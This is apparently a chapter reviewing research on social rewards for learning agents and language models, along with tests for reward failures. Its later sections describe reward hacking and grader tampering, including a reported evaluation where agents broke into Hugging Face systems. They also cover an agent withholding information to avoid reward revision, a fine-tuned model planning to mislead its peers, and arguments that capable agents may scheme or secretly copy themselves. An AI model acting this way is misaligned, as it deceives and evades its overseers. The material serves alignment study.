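The designer will rarely know Q exactly. Mann finds that a wide range of weaker and stronger reductions still beats paying a flat amount for being right, and that the range is wider for easier questions and larger groups. If the reduction is too strong, the majority is less accurate than under flat payments, because agents start choosing unpopular options they believe are wrong. Paying agents extra for agreeing with earlier choices reduces accuracy sharply. Mann suggests starting with a small reduction and increasing it gradually while watching the results.

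This theoretical result assumes that agents respond rationally to the payments, that someone eventually learns the right answer, and that the private signals are independent and not systematically wrong. Several copies of the same AI model could easily violate the last assumption, since they may share the same mistakes even when none can see the others' choices. The scheme suits only a designer who acts on the majority's answer. Agents that copy others' choices would better serve people who each rely on a single agent's answer.

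## Training agents with a social reward

The calculations so far assume that each agent finds its best policy. Agents that learn by trial and error may not find it, and when several learn at once, each one's best action keeps changing as the others learn. The experiments below gave learning agents a social reward and recorded what they did.

### Sharing rewards in Clean Up and Harvest

Many of these experiments use two games described earlier. In Clean Up, somebody has to leave the apples to clean a river, and in Harvest, picking too many apples slows their regrowth. Each apple is worth 1 point. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that fires it.

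Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents with a simple shared reward:

r = own reward + η · (sum of the other agents' rewards)

The researchers tried values of the weight η from 0 to 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games. With that weight, an agent gains from giving up an apple if the other four agents then get at least two more between them. Agents trained with the social reward collected more as a group than agents trained only on their own rewards, over five random seeds for each of the five best settings.

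The apples were very unevenly divided, though. In Clean Up, Jaques and colleagues found no solution with a group score above 20 in which every agent earned more than 0. Some agents never received any reward from the game. The formula allows this because an agent that spends the whole episode at the river still gets 0.85 points for every apple another agent eats.

A group total can mislead in Harvest too. If one agent fails to learn to collect apples, the others have less competition, so the apples last longer and the total goes up. The researchers left such runs out of their main results.

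The shared reward was a side experiment. The paper's main method rewards an agent for influencing what others do, measured by how much its action changes the probabilities of their actions. The agent doesn't need to see anyone else's reward. In a test where one agent could free another from a box, agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, and ordinary agents never did. The influence reward also raised the group's total in both apple games. But Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways.

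### Adding fairness to altruism

If the problem is that some agents get nothing, a designer can reward equality as well. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, replaced each agent's reward with

u = (α · R_self^ρ + (1 − α) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

This formula is a weighted version of the power mean from the discussion of combining people. The coefficient α sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it dislikes inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal results more. The paper says that agents ignore inequality at ρ = 0, but under its formula this happens at ρ = 1. R_self and R_other are total future rewards, because two agents who take turns eating would look unequal at every step.

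The table shows what an agent with α = 0.3 makes of three ways to divide some apples.

| Agent gets | Other gets | Utility with ρ = 1 | Utility with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With ρ = 1, the agent's reward is highest when the other agent eats everything. Lowering ρ to 0.2 makes an equal split the most rewarding outcome, even though two apples are lost.

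Wei and colleagues tested these coefficients on pairs of agents in a hard version of Clean Up, where half of cleaning attempts fail. They compared four rewards, with ten training runs for each. Inequity aversion, proposed by Hughes and colleagues, subtracts points when an agent earns more or less than others. Equality is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything.

| Reward | Points per 1,000 steps | Equality | Runs where both agents cleaned |
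|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

When the agents shared rewards without regard for fairness, one agent cleaned while the other ate in all ten runs. As in the earlier experiment, the total reward rose, but one agent got almost nothing.

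Agents rewarded only for the group's average collected fewer apples than agents also rewarded for equality. This was a failure of learning, because the average-only agents would have collected at least as many if both kinds had found their best policies. They cleaned almost as often as the fairness agents but collected 0.64 points per cleaning action instead of 1.03. Rewarding equality seems to have helped the agents find a better arrangement, in which both agents cleaned and both collected apples.

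Lowering α made agents less selfish and led them to clean more, up to a point, but equality fell sharply when α was very small. Lowering ρ divided the work and the apples more evenly without changing the total amount of cleaning.

In Harvest, agents trained with the same kind of reward earned 720 points per 1,000 steps, compared with 580 for agents trained on the average reward and 490 for agents trained only on their own reward. Each method was run only once. All the agents do the same job in Harvest, so fairness matters less than it does when some agents have to do unrewarded work. Every method produced an equality of at least 0.88, and in a test with five agents, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference.

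Wei and colleagues searched for good values of α and ρ in each game, so a designer with a new game would probably have to search again. Their agents also learned slowly and tended not to punish free riders.

### When the game's rewards change

A social reward of fixed size can stop working when the agent's own rewards grow. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens worth x points. In the game with the caps, x has to be at least 1 for Bill and Rose to cooperate. If all their payoffs become five times larger, x has to be at least 5, and agents that still exchange 1-point tokens go back to keeping their caps.

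Their own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences between rewards instead:

1. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward.
4. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

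Suppose Bill always keeps his cap and Rose always gives hers, so that he gets 3 each time and she gets 0. Bill sends 3, and Rose sends back 0 − 3 = −3. This swaps their payoffs, so Bill's reward becomes 0 and Rose's becomes 3. Bill would now get 2 for giving and 0 for keeping when Rose gives, and 3 for giving and 1 for keeping when she keeps, so giving is dominant. It would still be dominant if the payoffs were five times larger, because the differences would also be five times larger.

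The proof assumes that Rose's average has already fallen to 0. If Bill keeps his cap for the first time after a long period of mutual giving, her average is still about 2. She sends back about −1, and Bill ends up with about 2, about the same as if he had given. He loses more as her average falls.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Harvest with 12 agents, and in Coin with two or four agents. In Coin, an agent gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. With constant rewards, agents trained with DRIVE and MATE cooperated the most in Coin and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

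The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways. One raised them steadily until they were five times larger, one shrank them to about 2% of their original size, one raised them in steps, and one made them rise and fall. The first three had no significant effect on DRIVE. The last caused brief drops in cooperation when the rewards came close to zero, but the agents recovered. MATE withstood only the steady increase, and only in Harvest. Otherwise it was sometimes worse than having no incentive. Its token stayed at 1 throughout. A designer could adjust the token, but would have to notice the change in rewards and know its size.

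DRIVE depends on honest reports, because an agent that reports a false difference can cause others to lose points they should have kept. The proof also assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. Altmann and colleagues mention worn sensors as a possible cause of changing rewards, but the assumption fails if only one robot's sensor wears out.

### Moral rewards for language models

Developers can train language models with a reward too. The model writes an answer, the answer earns a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small model that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They compared four rewards:

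| Name | What the model is rewarded for |
|---|---|
| Game | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | Both players' payoffs added together |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the last round, and nothing else |
| Game and deontological | Its own payoff minus the same penalty |

These names come from two ethical theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences for everyone, and deontology by whether they follow a rule.

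The purely deontological reward replaces the agent's game payoff instead of adding to it. This affects what a model should do when its partner defects. In the game with the caps, giving lowers Bill's payoff by 1 and raises Rose's by 2, so the utilitarian reward favours giving in every round, even if Rose never gives back. Under the purely deontological reward, Bill should give after Rose gives, but he has no reason to prefer either action after she keeps her cap. With the combined reward, a penalty above 1 makes him give after she gives, if he considers only the current round. After she keeps, he can keep too, without penalty.

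In experiments with five random seeds, Tennant and colleagues found that training on the game payoff alone produced a selfish strategy, and that further training with a moral reward could make the model unlearn it. Some of the moral strategies also carried over to other games. The four tested, including the Stag Hunt and Chicken, all had two players and two choices, like the training game.

*Pedagogical Games* trains language models with moral rewards on games that contain only numbers and no moral language, then tests whether the effect extends to unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only when the training game was a repeated public goods game and the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games did not transfer. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore teach a model how to play similar games without making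 it less harmful elsewhere.

Other researchers reward a model's moral reasoning directly. *MoralReason* (2025) trained models on written dilemmas and scored them on unfamiliar ones by how closely they followed a chosen moral theory. Training raised the score from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express, was harder to teach. These scores measure how a model answers questions about dilemmas. They don't show whether it would give up its own points, or whether it has adopted the moral goal rather than just learned what earns reward.

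### Why summed rewards can be exploited

The utilitarian reward works well when both agents have it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when only one does.

In the main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player is secretly dealt rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players send each other one message and then each claim some coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

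Two greedy players both claim all ten coins and get five each. Those five are worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all ten, that player gets 100 and the other gets 0, an average of 50. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so both do better this way over many rounds.

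Piche and colleagues compared three ways to train a model:

- With ordinary rewards, each model learns from its own points. The training plays each game several times, compares every result with the average of the other attempts, and makes the choices in better-than-average games more likely.
- With summed rewards, training works the same way, but each model's reward is the total for both players.
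- With Advantage Alignment, each model learns from its own points, but its training also takes account of how its choices affect the other player, depending on how well the model has been doing.

The third method uses an action's advantage, which is how much better the result was than the agent could expect on average from that situation. Write A₁ for the agent's own advantage and A₂ for its partner's. Training strengthens or weakens the action at step t in proportion to

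A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · M

where M is the discounted sum of the agent's own advantages on earlier steps, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. In effect, M is a weight on the partner's interests that changes with the history of the game.

Suppose an action lowers the agent's advantage by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, and that β · γ = 1. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent and M is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes the action more likely. If they have gone badly and M is −1, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes it less likely. The agent learns to be generous to partners who treat it well and to punish those who don't. Training requires the partner's advantages, but running the finished model doesn't.

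The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight random seeds per method. The greedy opponents are models trained on ordinary rewards.

| Training method | With an agent trained the same way | Against a greedy opponent | Greedy opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

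Agents with summed rewards did almost as well as possible with each other but very badly against greedy opponents. This is partly because the reward counts the opponent's gain in full, so the agent isn't penalized for being exploited. When the opponent has the winning hand, letting it take every coin gives the highest total, however greedy it has been in the past.

The reward accounts for only part of the damage, however. An agent that maximised the total perfectly would still claim all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand. It would get half of them, worth 50, in about half of the rounds, for an average of 25. The trained agents averaged only 17.5. They had trained only with partners that shared their goal, which probably left them unprepared for a greedy one. Training them against a mixture of partners might bring them closer to 25, but they would still earn less than the 27.5 that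 an agent gets if it is also greedy.

Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded a shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, and it was exploited in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Advantage Alignment avoids most of this loss but is less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, which helps explain why its agents earned less with each other than agents trained on summed rewards did. Its agents also took advantage of a generous partner, earning 44.9 where an agent trained on summed rewards earned 37.1. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, training broke down in all three runs.

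They also trained new agents to earn as much as possible against a partner that no longer learned. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agents learned to cooperate, because greed earned them less. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training, they learned to exploit it. Some claimed that scissors beats rock and that they should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed.

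Training with ordinary rewards made every model tested greedy in all three of the paper's games, including some that had started out fairly cooperative. Training agents separately on their own tasks could therefore remove cooperative behaviour the models already had.

### Social behaviour without a social reward

A designer can also influence social behaviour through examples, documents or instructions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a moral utility function to calculate the best choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to copy them. The function still determines the right choice, but the model learns from worked answers rather than a reward, so the designer has to be able to calculate those answers.

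*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on different sets of generated news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. Each set gave people a different main motive. In the prosocial set, people mostly use AI to help others, and in the antisocial set they mostly use it to exploit others. The copies were trained on more than 12,000 documents from each set. Because the models sometimes failed to answer in the required format, the researchers then used a short round of reinforcement learning to train them on software tools, but no part of the training rewarded cooperation.

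They tested the models in a fishing game. Five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons are left and the lake refills. Every agent is told to maximise its own long-term income.

| Group | Reached month 12 | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Five reference agents | 5 of 5 | 12.0 months |
| Five prosocial agents | 6 of 15 | 9.3 months |
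| Five antisocial agents | 0 of 15 | 1.1 months |
| Four reference agents and one prosocial agent | 14 of 15 | 11.7 months |
| Four reference agents and one antisocial agent | 0 of 15 | 3.7 months |

The reference agents received only the training on tools. Prosocial groups lasted much longer than antisocial ones, but they did worse than the reference groups, which always kept the lake alive. The documents therefore didn't make the original model more cooperative in this game, and they couldn't have, because the reference groups already had a perfect record. Training on the documents may have damaged something else that the task needs. Kumar and colleagues report that the additional training reduced the formatting failures but didn't eliminate them.

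The harmful effect is clearer, since a single antisocial agent ruined every group it joined. It took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10, and in every run it privately planned to mislead them. When the researchers repeated their tests on a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, replacing one agent had a similar effect. But groups of identical agents behaved differently, and even the reference groups collapsed half the time.

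Like agents with summed rewards, the prosocial models were somewhat easy to exploit. In a separate game, a model could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times the amount sent and could return some of it. After seeing that a person had exploited others ten times in a row, the prosocial models still sent that person $4.30 on average, while the antisocial models sent almost nothing.

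Finally, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, didn't train their models at all. Social value orientation is a measure of how much weight people give to others' outcomes relative to their own. Participants divide points between themselves and someone else in six questions, and the researchers convert their average choices to an angle:

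angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

People who score between about 22° and 57° count as cooperative, and those between −12° and 22° count as individualists. The angle shows only roughly how much weight a person gives to others, so a designer can't get a precise weight for a social reward from it. For example, an agent that maximised its own points plus w times the other person's points would score about 37° for any w between roughly 0.43 and 1.

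Saponara and colleagues put a participant's six choices and the resulting angle into the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. The model then played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take a pot or pass. Whoever takes the pot gets 75% of it and ends the game. Passing makes the pot larger but gives the other player the chance to take it. If nobody takes the pot, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the final pot equally in the other.

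The researchers repeated this for 56 profiles, weighted by how common each was among the human participants, and compared the results with what people did. Across eight models, the profiles reduced the average distance from human behaviour by 25% in the first version and 36% in the second. More prosocial profiles generally made models less likely to take the pot. Even with the profiles, only two of the eight models were closer to human behaviour than a random player in the first version.

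Success here means acting like people, which may not be best for the group. In the version with an equal final split, GPT-5.1 without a profile always passed, so the pot reached its full size. Making it act more like people who sometimes take the pot early would lower the players' total payoff.

The models' own answers to the six questions were unstable. Changing the order of the options shifted the scores, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the researchers asked it to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. The scores also didn't predict how the models played without a profile. A prompt can set which preferences a model acts on, but a designer shouldn't assume that the model has those preferences without the prompt.

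Training on documents changes the model itself, so it can affect behavior in situations the designer never considered. Instructions are easy to change, but they work only while they are in the prompt, and another instruction might override them. A social reward requires more work than either, but it lets the designer specify exactly which outcomes should count.

### Which results recur

The most consistent result is that agents trained only on their own rewards cooperate poorly in social dilemmas. Wei and colleagues found this with small neural networks, and Piche and colleagues found it with several families of language models. This doesn't show that every model needs a social reward, because untrained models vary widely and the reference agents in the fishing game managed their lake well.

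Training agents on the sum of their rewards increased the group's total in Clean Up, Harvest and Trust-and-Split. The severe inequality appeared in both studies of Clean Up, one with two agents and one with five, but that is a single game, in which cleaning and eating happen in different places. Exploitation of generous agents is a more general concern because it recurs across different games and training methods.

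The evidence for the proposed remedies is narrower. The evidence that combining altruism with fairness helps comes mainly from two agents in Clean Up. Advantage Alignment succeeded in three games, but only with models from the Qwen2.5 family. DRIVE worked in three kinds of game with 20 runs each, always with agents that reported honestly. The social value orientation results come from two versions of one game, and the results on how prosocial documents affect group survival come from one fishing simulation.

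## Testing the reward and finding its failures

An agent can behave well throughout training and still have a reward that will fail later. Each of the five tests below is meant to reveal a different failure. The designer can run the first test before training, using only the reward formula and a list of actions. The other four require a trained agent.

| Test | Failure it detects | Sign of the failure |
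|---|---|---|
| List every action's total reward | Ties | The choice changes when the list is in a different order |
| Look at single episodes | Serious failures behind a good average | The worst episodes are far worse than the average |
| Raise the agent's own rewards | A weight too small for higher stakes | The agent helps less as its own task gains value |
| Compare predictions with outcomes | Exploitation of the estimator | Predicted success rises but actual success doesn't |
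| Separate the reward from the goal | Pursuit of the reward itself | The agent follows the reward when the two conflict |

### Ties between actions

With a weight of exactly 15, helping a little and helping fully both give the warehouse robot 18.5 points. Many programs break such a tie by taking whichever action comes first in the list. A designer who listed helping fully first would see the robot help fully every time and would wrongly conclude that the weight was large enough.

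Berga found this problem in the agent that adds up scores for personal values, rules, suspected deception and fairness. The agent's catalogue has four selfish actions, four cooperative ones and idle waiting. Berga tested five configurations, starting each run from one of ten proposed actions, such as declaring war or hoarding resources. In all 50 runs the agent chose to harvest resources sustainably, because five actions had tied and that one came first in the catalogue.

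Berga had specified an expected action for 41 of the runs. The agent took that action in 11 of them (26.8%), and in all 11 the expected action was sustainable harvesting.

Idle waiting was one of the five tied actions, so the formula rated doing nothing as highly as sharing resources or proposing peace. The agent's behaviour didn't reveal this flaw because it cooperated in all 50 runs, but it would have waited in every run if idle waiting had come first in the catalogue. Berga suggests, among other remedies, choosing at random between tied actions, but the agent would then wait idly about a fifth of the time. The designer needs to work out what should separate the tied actions and add it to the reward.

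Listing each part of the reward separately also helps. In one configuration, the penalty for suspected deception took 26 points off both of the actions for which Berga gives a full breakdown. Gathering everything greedily scored −26.26 and negotiating a pact scored −22.15. Because the penalty is the same for both actions, it doesn't affect the choice between them, and they would still be 4.11 points apart without it. Berga concludes that this penalty dominates the other parts, but for these two actions it does so only in size. A designer can find parts like this by removing each one in turn and checking whether the ranking changes.

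Near-ties also matter, because small errors in the learned Q-values can change which action the agent chooses. Helping fully beats helping a little by only 0.2 points with a weight of 16, but by 1 point with a weight of 20.

### Single episodes

Suppose two robots each handle ten orders a day for 100 days.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed orders | 1 every day | None on 90 days, all 10 on the other 10 |
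| Average missed per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with more than one miss | 0% | 10% |
| Average missed in the worst tenth of days | 1 | 10 |

Both robots load 90% of orders onto the truck. If the ten orders are boxes of medicine for a hospital that can manage with nine, the first robot never causes a shortage, while the second leaves the hospital with nothing on ten days.

The measures in the last two rows of the table revealed the differences between the agents in the animal-killing experiment. Singh and colleagues also trained agents with limits of one, two and four killings per episode. As the limit increased, the average number of killings in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. The average game score hardly changed, at 34.2, 34.0 and 33.2, so the score alone would not have shown the extra killings.

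The game's achievement record undercounts failures because it includes each type of creature only once per episode, so an agent that kills ten cows looks the same as one that kills a single cow. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote a detector that compares the creatures before and after every step, and they checked it on an agent that never attacks and on one that always does. They also scored every agent in the same environment, without penalties and without ending an episode after a violation. Some agents were trained with those early endings, and scoring them the same way would have given them less time to do harm.

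An agent may also pass a test because it would rarely have broken the rule anyway. In another of the paper's tasks, the agent wasn't supposed to kill hostile creatures more than five squares away. An agent with no ethical reward did this only about 1.4 times in every 100,000 steps, too rarely for the task to test whether any method reduced these kills. The designer should first confirm that an agent without the social reward fails the test.

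Finding rare failures takes many test episodes. If an agent fails in 0.4% of episodes, a test of 100 episodes will find no failure about two-thirds of the time. It takes about 750 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 1,000 copies of the agent each run one episode a day, they will produce about four failures daily.

### Rising stakes

If the warehouse robot's own rewards triple to 30, 24 and 15, the threshold weight also triples, from 15 to 45. A weight of 20, which was large enough before, is now much too small.

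| Own rewards multiplied by | A: own task | B: help a little | C: help fully | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 22 | 23 | C |
| 2 | 28 | 30 | 28 | B |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 33 | A or B |
| 4 | 48 | 46 | 38 | A |

The robot stops helping fully once its own rewards have risen by more than a third. Whether that is a failure depends on why they rose. The robot may be right to help less if stocked shelves really have become three times as valuable and the order hasn't. But if somebody only changed the units of the shelf-stocking reward, they should have changed the weight to match.

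Some rules should hold no matter how valuable the task is, and a fixed weight can't guarantee that. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a population of copies of one agent, each of which can complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In every round, the environment rewards one of the two actions. Copies that chose that action multiply, and the rest disappear.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and conduct in the other 20%. If every copy always chooses the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. A copy that chooses with these probabilities earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 80% for one that always chooses the task.

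The paper uses a formula, rather than data about people, to generate the judgments of the "human" environment that gives the reward. Each situation has a task value T and a conduct value C, both ranging from 0.25 to 3. C measures how much is at stake in following the rule. When C is below 2, the simulated humans reward the task more often the more T exceeds C. When C is 2 or more, they never reward it.

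Brennan and colleagues then fit a "fixed linear policy", which chooses the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(2.18T − 2.98C))

The weights 2.18 and 2.98 fit this environment best. At C = 2.5, where the simulated humans never reward the task, the policy still chooses it 0.5% of the time when T is 1, 29% when T is 3, and 99.6% when T is 6. Once T is above about 3.4, the policy breaks the rule more often than not. Setting the weight on T to zero would remove this threshold, but the policy would then choose the task at most half the time, even where humans nearly always reward it.

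The alternative is a learned policy that counts how often humans have rewarded the task in each situation and chooses the task about that often. After 20,000 rounds, it broke the rule at C = 2.5 only about 0.7% of the time at every task value it had encountered. Matching these frequencies makes sense if all the copies share a fate, but the designer of a warehouse robot would usually want the best action every time. The stakes test doesn't depend on whether the copies share a fate, because an agent should never take an action that people never accept.

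To run the test, the designer raises the value of the task while keeping the rule and the agent's experience the same. The paper does this with several small learners, including neural networks. The table shows how often each learner broke the rule at C = 2.5.

| Learner | Task values seen in training (up to 3) | Task value of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy with learned weights | 1% at a value of 1, then rising | 99.9% |
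| Learned policy that counts rewards | About 0.7% | 50% |
| Network that predicts the rewarded action | Low | 9% |
| Network that repeats its own rewarded actions | 0% | 69% |

Both networks kept training on their whole history. The last network did best in the range it had trained on but broke the rule most of the time outside it. A designer who tested only stakes in that range would have chosen this network. The counting policy had no data for a task value of 6, so it used its starting guess of 50%.

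The designer should repeat the test after any further training. Brennan and colleagues calculate what happens when a counting agent that has learned to follow a rule moves to an environment that rewards only the task. If the agent has seen humans reward the rule 100 times, it takes 100 task rewards before it breaks the rule at least half the time, but it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once after 12. With 1,000 human examples, the first violation comes after about 37. More examples therefore delay the first violation much less than they delay the point at which the agent breaks the rule half the time.

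In the experiments, networks that predicted the rewarded action broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 task-only rounds per situation when they kept training on their whole history. Without the old examples, they broke it more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 rounds. Mixing old examples into later training seems sensible, though these networks are far smaller than a language model.

### Predicted and actual success

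An agent that earns reward for a high estimated goal probability can raise the estimate without advancing the goal. Suppose the warehouse estimator relies on a camera and predicts success when it sees the parcel near the truck. The robot might learn to leave parcels in front of the camera, where nobody loads them. The records would then look something like this invented example:

| Stage of training | Predicted success | Actual success |
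|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Late | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A large gap alone doesn't prove exploitation, because the warehouse may have changed. To find the cause, the designer can run an earlier version of the robot alongside the new one. If the predictions are still accurate for the earlier version, the new robot's behaviour is causing the gap. If they are wrong for both, the estimator is probably out of date.

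The check needs little data when the estimator is far off. If the estimator predicts a rate of 0.90 and the actual rate is 0.75, the gap reaches two standard errors after about 16 orders. If the actual rate is 0.85, that takes about 144 orders.

The record of actual success has to come from something the agent can't alter, so customers' confirmations are better than a scanner the robot operates. The confirmations should also stay out of the reward, since the robot would otherwise have a reason to influence them.

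Agents sometimes target the grading system instead of doing the task. Brennan and colleagues describe a summer 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents each had a cybersecurity task in a separate computing environment. The agents used a shared software registry to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Independent investigators found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

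An estimator can also be wrong about events that never appeared in its data. Singh and colleagues trained one to score whole episodes, using examples in which no agent had broken the rule more than once. It scored an episode with 40 game points at −26.2 if the agent broke the rule once and −21.9 if the agent broke it three times. An agent that had already broken the rule once could therefore raise its score by breaking it twice more. The designer should check that the estimator correctly ranks outcomes worse than any in its data.

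### Gaps in the specification

A designer can fix the problems these tests find, but others will remain. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would state what an agent earns for every action in every possible circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, working out the terms takes effort, and a court can't enforce a term about something it can't observe.

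Reward designers also have limited time and can't think of everything, and current methods can't teach an agent everything the designers want to reward. The paper therefore calls errors in the reward "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The comparison is most useful for jobs where only some parts can be measured easily. A repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. The shop can count repairs more easily than it can check whether a diagnosis was honest. Economists have shown that the best contract may weaken or remove incentives for the measurable parts to protect the parts that can't be measured easily.

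The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot can also rush, which has an own reward of 4.5 and a goal probability of 0.95 but often causes unmeasured damage to other parcels. By the threshold formula, rushing beats careful full help at any weight above 10. But careful full help beats helping a little only at weights above 15, so no weight makes the robot choose it. A designer who can't measure the damage may do best with a weight between 6.67 and 14, which makes the robot help a little.

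People usually cope with gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract, and a worker who broke it could have to pay for it, get a bad reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes doesn't take the vase into account.

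Adding a penalty for changing the environment would protect the vase but could prevent the right action. Most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but they might not if the vase is sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution needs agents that can consult a society's rules and norms when the reward leaves something out. Their argument is an analogy, not tested on trained agents, but it gives a good reason to expect gaps in the reward even after careful testing, so a designer should plan to revise the reward after deployment.

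Revising the reward could be difficult with a more capable agent. If the agent predicts that people will rewrite its reward, it might withhold information to keep the one it has.

### Pursuing the goal or the reward

An agent that cares whether the order reaches the truck in time and one that cares only about its reward behave the same way as long as helping earns the most reward. To distinguish them, a designer could tell the robot that the scanner is faulty and gives credit for every parcel scanned, even those not loaded onto the truck. If the robot then scans parcels and leaves them on the floor, it is pursuing the reward.

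A robot may also have learned neither motive, only a habit of carrying parcels to the second robot. In that case, it will keep doing so when the second robot is on schedule, even though this doesn't help the customers.

Failing the scanner test is stronger evidence than passing it, because a robot that wants reward and suspects that someone is watching has a reason to pass by loading the parcel.

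Varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, because reward-seeking works in every task. Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in at most 100 episodes, while working out what earns reward can succeed in all 10,000.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

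If real training works like this model, using many partners and a wide range of stakes should reduce the failures caused by unfamiliar situations, but it may also make reward-seeking more likely.

Agents may also have motives similar to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. For example, an agent that wants its developers to keep using it might load the parcel even when it expects no reward, because it thinks the result will affect their decision. A designer who tests only for interest in immediate reward would miss this motive.

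### Rewards that depend on the agent's thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that "behaviorist" rewards can't prevent this problem. He calls a reward behaviorist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and what happens as a result. Almost every reward in the research literature is behaviorist, including the five forms of social reward described earlier.

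Byrnes argues that a penalty for stealing is in practice a penalty for getting caught, because the reward can only respond to what it detects. Suppose the warehouse robot gains 5 points by scanning a parcel without loading it and loses 20 if someone notices. Cheating then raises its expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25%. With a penalty of 100, that threshold falls to 5%. A larger penalty leaves fewer opportunities, but a capable agent can look for the ones that remain. Each time it cheats undetected, it earns a reward, so training makes it more likely to cheat again in similar circumstances.

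Byrnes predicts that a sufficiently capable agent trained this way will eventually scheme, appearing cooperative while looking for chances to do serious harm, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet. The argument is mainly about future systems that learn somewhat like brains, but Byrnes thinks it applies equally to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitating human text.

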